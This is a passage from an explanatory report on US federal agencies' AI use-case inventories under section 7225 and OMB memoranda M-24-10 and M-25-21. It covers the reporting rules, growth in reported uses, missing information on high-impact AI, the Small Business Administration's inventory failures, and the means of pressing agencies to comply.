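### What the statute added when EO 14110 fell

The revocation is an imperfect test of the statute because EO 13960 stayed in force. Even without the 2022 Act, that order would still have required agencies such as the Department of Energy to prepare an inventory.

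The statute made a clearer difference for independent regulatory agencies, because neither executive order covered them. OMB used the two Acts' definition of "agency" to apply M-24-10, and later M-25-21, to these agencies.

Two of these agencies have published inventories for 2025, but neither cites section 7225. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cites M-25-21. The Federal Reserve Board's *AI Use Case Inventory* cites M-25-21 and section 104 of the 2020 Act, which requires compliance plans rather than inventories. Among other agencies, the Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* page cites EO 14110, while the Environmental Protection Agency cites the 2022 Act and EO 13960. Agencies seem to follow OMB's instructions without paying much attention to the law behind them.

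Section 7225 requires an inventory but does not prescribe what an entry contains, and it exempts the Defense Department, so OMB was able to make two changes. It replaced the separate categories for rights and safety with a single category, "high-impact" AI, which has a different test for what qualifies. M-24-10 had also required agencies, including the Defense Department, to publish yearly totals for uses they did not have to list individually. OMB's list of required actions for the 2025 inventory does not include these totals.

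### OMB's replies to its critics

When OMB issued M-24-10, it also published a reply to comments on the draft. One commenter doubted that OMB could order agencies to stop using AI that broke the memorandum's risk rules. OMB answered that it had authority under the 2020 Act, section 7224(d) of the 2022 Act and its older powers over government information technology. The part of section 7224(d) it cited lets the Director address other concerns about privacy and government data. That provision expires in December 2027, after which OMB would have to rely on the 2020 Act and its older powers. OMB's authority over the inventory is much more explicit, since under section 7225 the Director must require one.

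Other commenters wanted narrower exemptions because they feared that an agency could shield a law enforcement or immigration system from the rules if it served some minor national security purpose. OMB replied, relying mainly on EO 14110, that its legal authorities made it inappropriate to cover national security systems. That reason no longer applied once the order was revoked, but OMB kept the exclusion in M-25-21. For the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, OMB cited exemptions in the 2022 Act, which it cannot change.

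OMB also rejected requests for stricter inventory rules, saying they could conflict with existing limits on publishing classified information, sensitive law enforcement information and personal data. Some commenters wanted OMB to make approval of an agency's budget depend on compliance. OMB declined to commit to that in advance, partly because the statutes and orders did not specify such a penalty.

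### The rules for the 2025 inventory

OMB originally gave agencies until 4 November 2025 to submit their inventories and until 2 December to publish them, according to internal guidance obtained by the trade publication FedScoop. The first deadline fell during a 43-day government shutdown. OMB moved the deadlines to 22 December 2025 for submission and 28 January 2026 for publication. The Environmental Protection Agency missed the new publication deadline by 13 days, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026).

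The *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* requires agencies to list AI uses that are in development, being piloted or in operation, as well as those retired since the previous inventory. If agencies are unsure whether something counts, they should include it. The form has questions about what problem the AI is meant to solve, who supplied it, what data went into it and whether it involves personal information, though not every question applies to every use. An agency that uses no AI must tell OMB and post a notice saying so.

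**Common commercial uses.** OMB lists 20 everyday uses that an agency can report together on a single form. They include:

- transcribing or summarizing meetings
- drafting documents and summarizing long reports
- using AI tools in word processors
- writing computer code
- sorting email and help desk requests
- planning travel routes
- unlocking phones with facial recognition

The agency only has to certify which of these uses it has and publish the list. Any high-impact use among them needs its own entry.

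OMB considers it impracticable for agencies to report every use of commercial AI individually, but says that "to fulfill statutory obligations" agencies cannot omit these uses entirely. EO 13960 excludes AI in common commercial products, so the obligation presumably comes from the 2022 Act. OMB therefore seems to accept the literal reading of section 7225. In the earlier example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would have to certify that its staff use AI in their word processors, but would not have to describe how.

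**Research.** Agencies can leave out AI that they use to carry out basic or applied research. But they must list it if the research aims to develop a particular application for the agency, if the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or if there is an approved agreement to move the AI into the agency's operations. The Commission's pipe-crack prototype would therefore go on the list.

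Section 7225 has no such exclusion. The argument that pure research is not yet a "use" is weaker at an agency such as NASA, where research is much of the mission, because OMB's definition of a use case includes AI that an agency designs or develops to advance its mission.

**Withholding entries.** An agency may keep a use out of its public inventory if publishing it would be inconsistent with law or government-wide policy. OMB's example is the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. If only some details are protected, the agency must publish the rest of the entry. It may not withhold a use merely because the public never deals with the system, or to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment.

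Each agency decides for itself whether to leave a use out of the public version of its inventory, but it has to state that decision in the entry it sends to OMB. This lets OMB question the decision. Outsiders cannot see which uses are missing.

### What agencies have reported

Agencies have been slow to correct the gaps and errors that GAO found in the fiscal year 2022 inventories. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies about the inventories and other AI requirements. GAO reported that 16 of those agencies had not implemented theirs by July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security offered its 2023 inventory as evidence that it had fixed the problems, but GAO still found gaps.

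The number of AI uses reported by 11 agencies nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to a July 2025 GAO report. Their uses of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose from 32 to 282. GAO took the agencies' entries from OMB's combined inventories and asked the agencies which entries involved generative AI. It had chosen these agencies because they had reported generative AI, so their growth may not be typical.

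Agencies reported 3,611 AI use cases for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That article puts the increase over 2024 at 105%, while *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by the Washington think tank Brookings, puts it at 69%. The percentages differ because they start from different 2024 totals. Government Executive uses 1,757, the count in an early version of OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), while Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130. The 69% figure is probably the better estimate, since the early count seems to have missed several hundred uses.

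| Inventory | Uses reported | Agencies counted |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2022 | 1,241 | 20 large civilian agencies |
| 2023 | 571 | 11 selected agencies |
| 2024 | 1,110 | The same 11 agencies |
| 2024 | 1,757 in an early count; about 2,130 implied by Brookings | All reporting agencies |
| 2025 | 3,611 | All reporting agencies |

Even the 69% figure overstates the growth in actual use. NASA reported 390 uses for fiscal year 2022, 18 for 2024 and 425 for 2025. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that a NASA spokeswoman attributed the latest jump to changes in reporting, including the addition of research and development projects. That jump accounts for more than a quarter of the government-wide increase, but the other agencies together still reported about 1,000 more uses than in 2024.

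The number of agencies reporting uses has also grown, from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025 by Brookings' count. Nine of the 41 were reporting for the first time. Government Executive puts the 2025 total at 56, perhaps because it includes agencies that submitted forms without listing individual uses. Brookings cautions that agencies report their own uses and interpret the instructions differently. Some also do not give each use a permanent identification number, which makes systems hard to track from year to year. The data also leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative.

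### Missing information about high-impact AI

In their 2025 inventories, agencies labeled 445 AI uses high-impact, almost half of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. For each high-impact use in full operation, an agency must report whether it tested the AI beforehand, assessed its likely effects, arranged an independent review and gave people a way to appeal. Brookings found that more than 85% of these entries lacked some required information.

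A blank field does not prove that an agency skipped the test or review. Agencies also had until 3 April 2026 to put the risk controls in place, more than two months after their inventories were due. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around that date, with some adding detail and others removing the high-impact label.

The high-impact label depends heavily on judgment. Under the Biden administration's rules, a use could qualify if AI significantly influenced a decision. Now the AI's output must be a "principal basis" for the decision or action. Agencies decided that 110 of the uses they listed were not high-impact, although OMB's rules presume that they are. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the new test was extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said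 it was hard to apply when AI informs a person who then makes the decision.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that, despite the change, 85% of those that agencies had previously labeled as affecting rights or safety were still in the higher-risk group. Agencies downgraded 32 uses, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and moved eight into the high-impact category.

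### The Small Business Administration's missing inventories

The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no inventory for 2021 through 2024. Its officials told GAO they had thought it had nothing to report for 2021 through 2023. But the SBA had adopted a machine learning tool in 2021 to help prevent fraud in pandemic loan programs, according to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*. The officials missed the tool because they had not asked about AI outside the office of the Chief Information Officer.

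For 2024, the Small Business Administration (SBA) had an internal list of 21 AI uses and had promised on its website to publish an inventory by December. It never published the 2024 inventory, and officials could not explain why. The staff responsible had left without documenting their decisions. The SBA published an inventory of seven uses on 12 March 2026, six weeks after the deadline.

In its earlier review, in 2023, GAO did not identify the unlisted fraud tool and counted the SBA among three agencies that had reported no uses for AI.

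The SBA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found more problems in September 2026. The agency had not convened its AI governance board and had no process for identifying high-impact uses, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). Its inventory also left out a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact because it could flag loans as fraudulent, but SBA managers disagreed.

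Bracken also describes a $300,000 fraud-prevention contract that the SBA signed with the data company Palantir in January 2026. Agencies have to list planned uses, and section 7225 requires them to maintain their inventories. If the contract is for the same project, the SBA might still argue that the project started too late for the December submission. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including collecting AI uses from across the agency and updating the inventory at least once a year.

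### Who can press an agency to comply

OMB has the most direct influence, since it issues the instructions, reviews the submissions and has a central role in agencies' budgets. But it has not committed to any particular penalty. It also declined to meet with GAO for a September 2025 review of federal AI requirements and did not respond to a request for comments on the draft.

GAO and the inspectors general can investigate an agency and publish what they find, but they cannot order it to publish an inventory. Inspectors general may be better placed to find unlisted systems because each works within a single agency. Auditors found the SBA's omissions by looking beyond the published list and asking officials what the agency was using.

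A member of the public would have a hard time enforcing OMB's instructions in court, because both M-24-10 and M-25-21 state that they do not create rights or obligations for the public. A lawsuit based on section 7225 itself would have a better chance, though the Act gives agencies several possible defenses.

Congress can ask for audits, question officials or change the law. In May 2026, the House Small Business Committee advanced a bill that would require the Small Business Administration to report annually on its AI use. Senator Peters's 2024 bill, the PREPARED for AI Act, would have changed the government-wide inventory, but Congress did not pass it.
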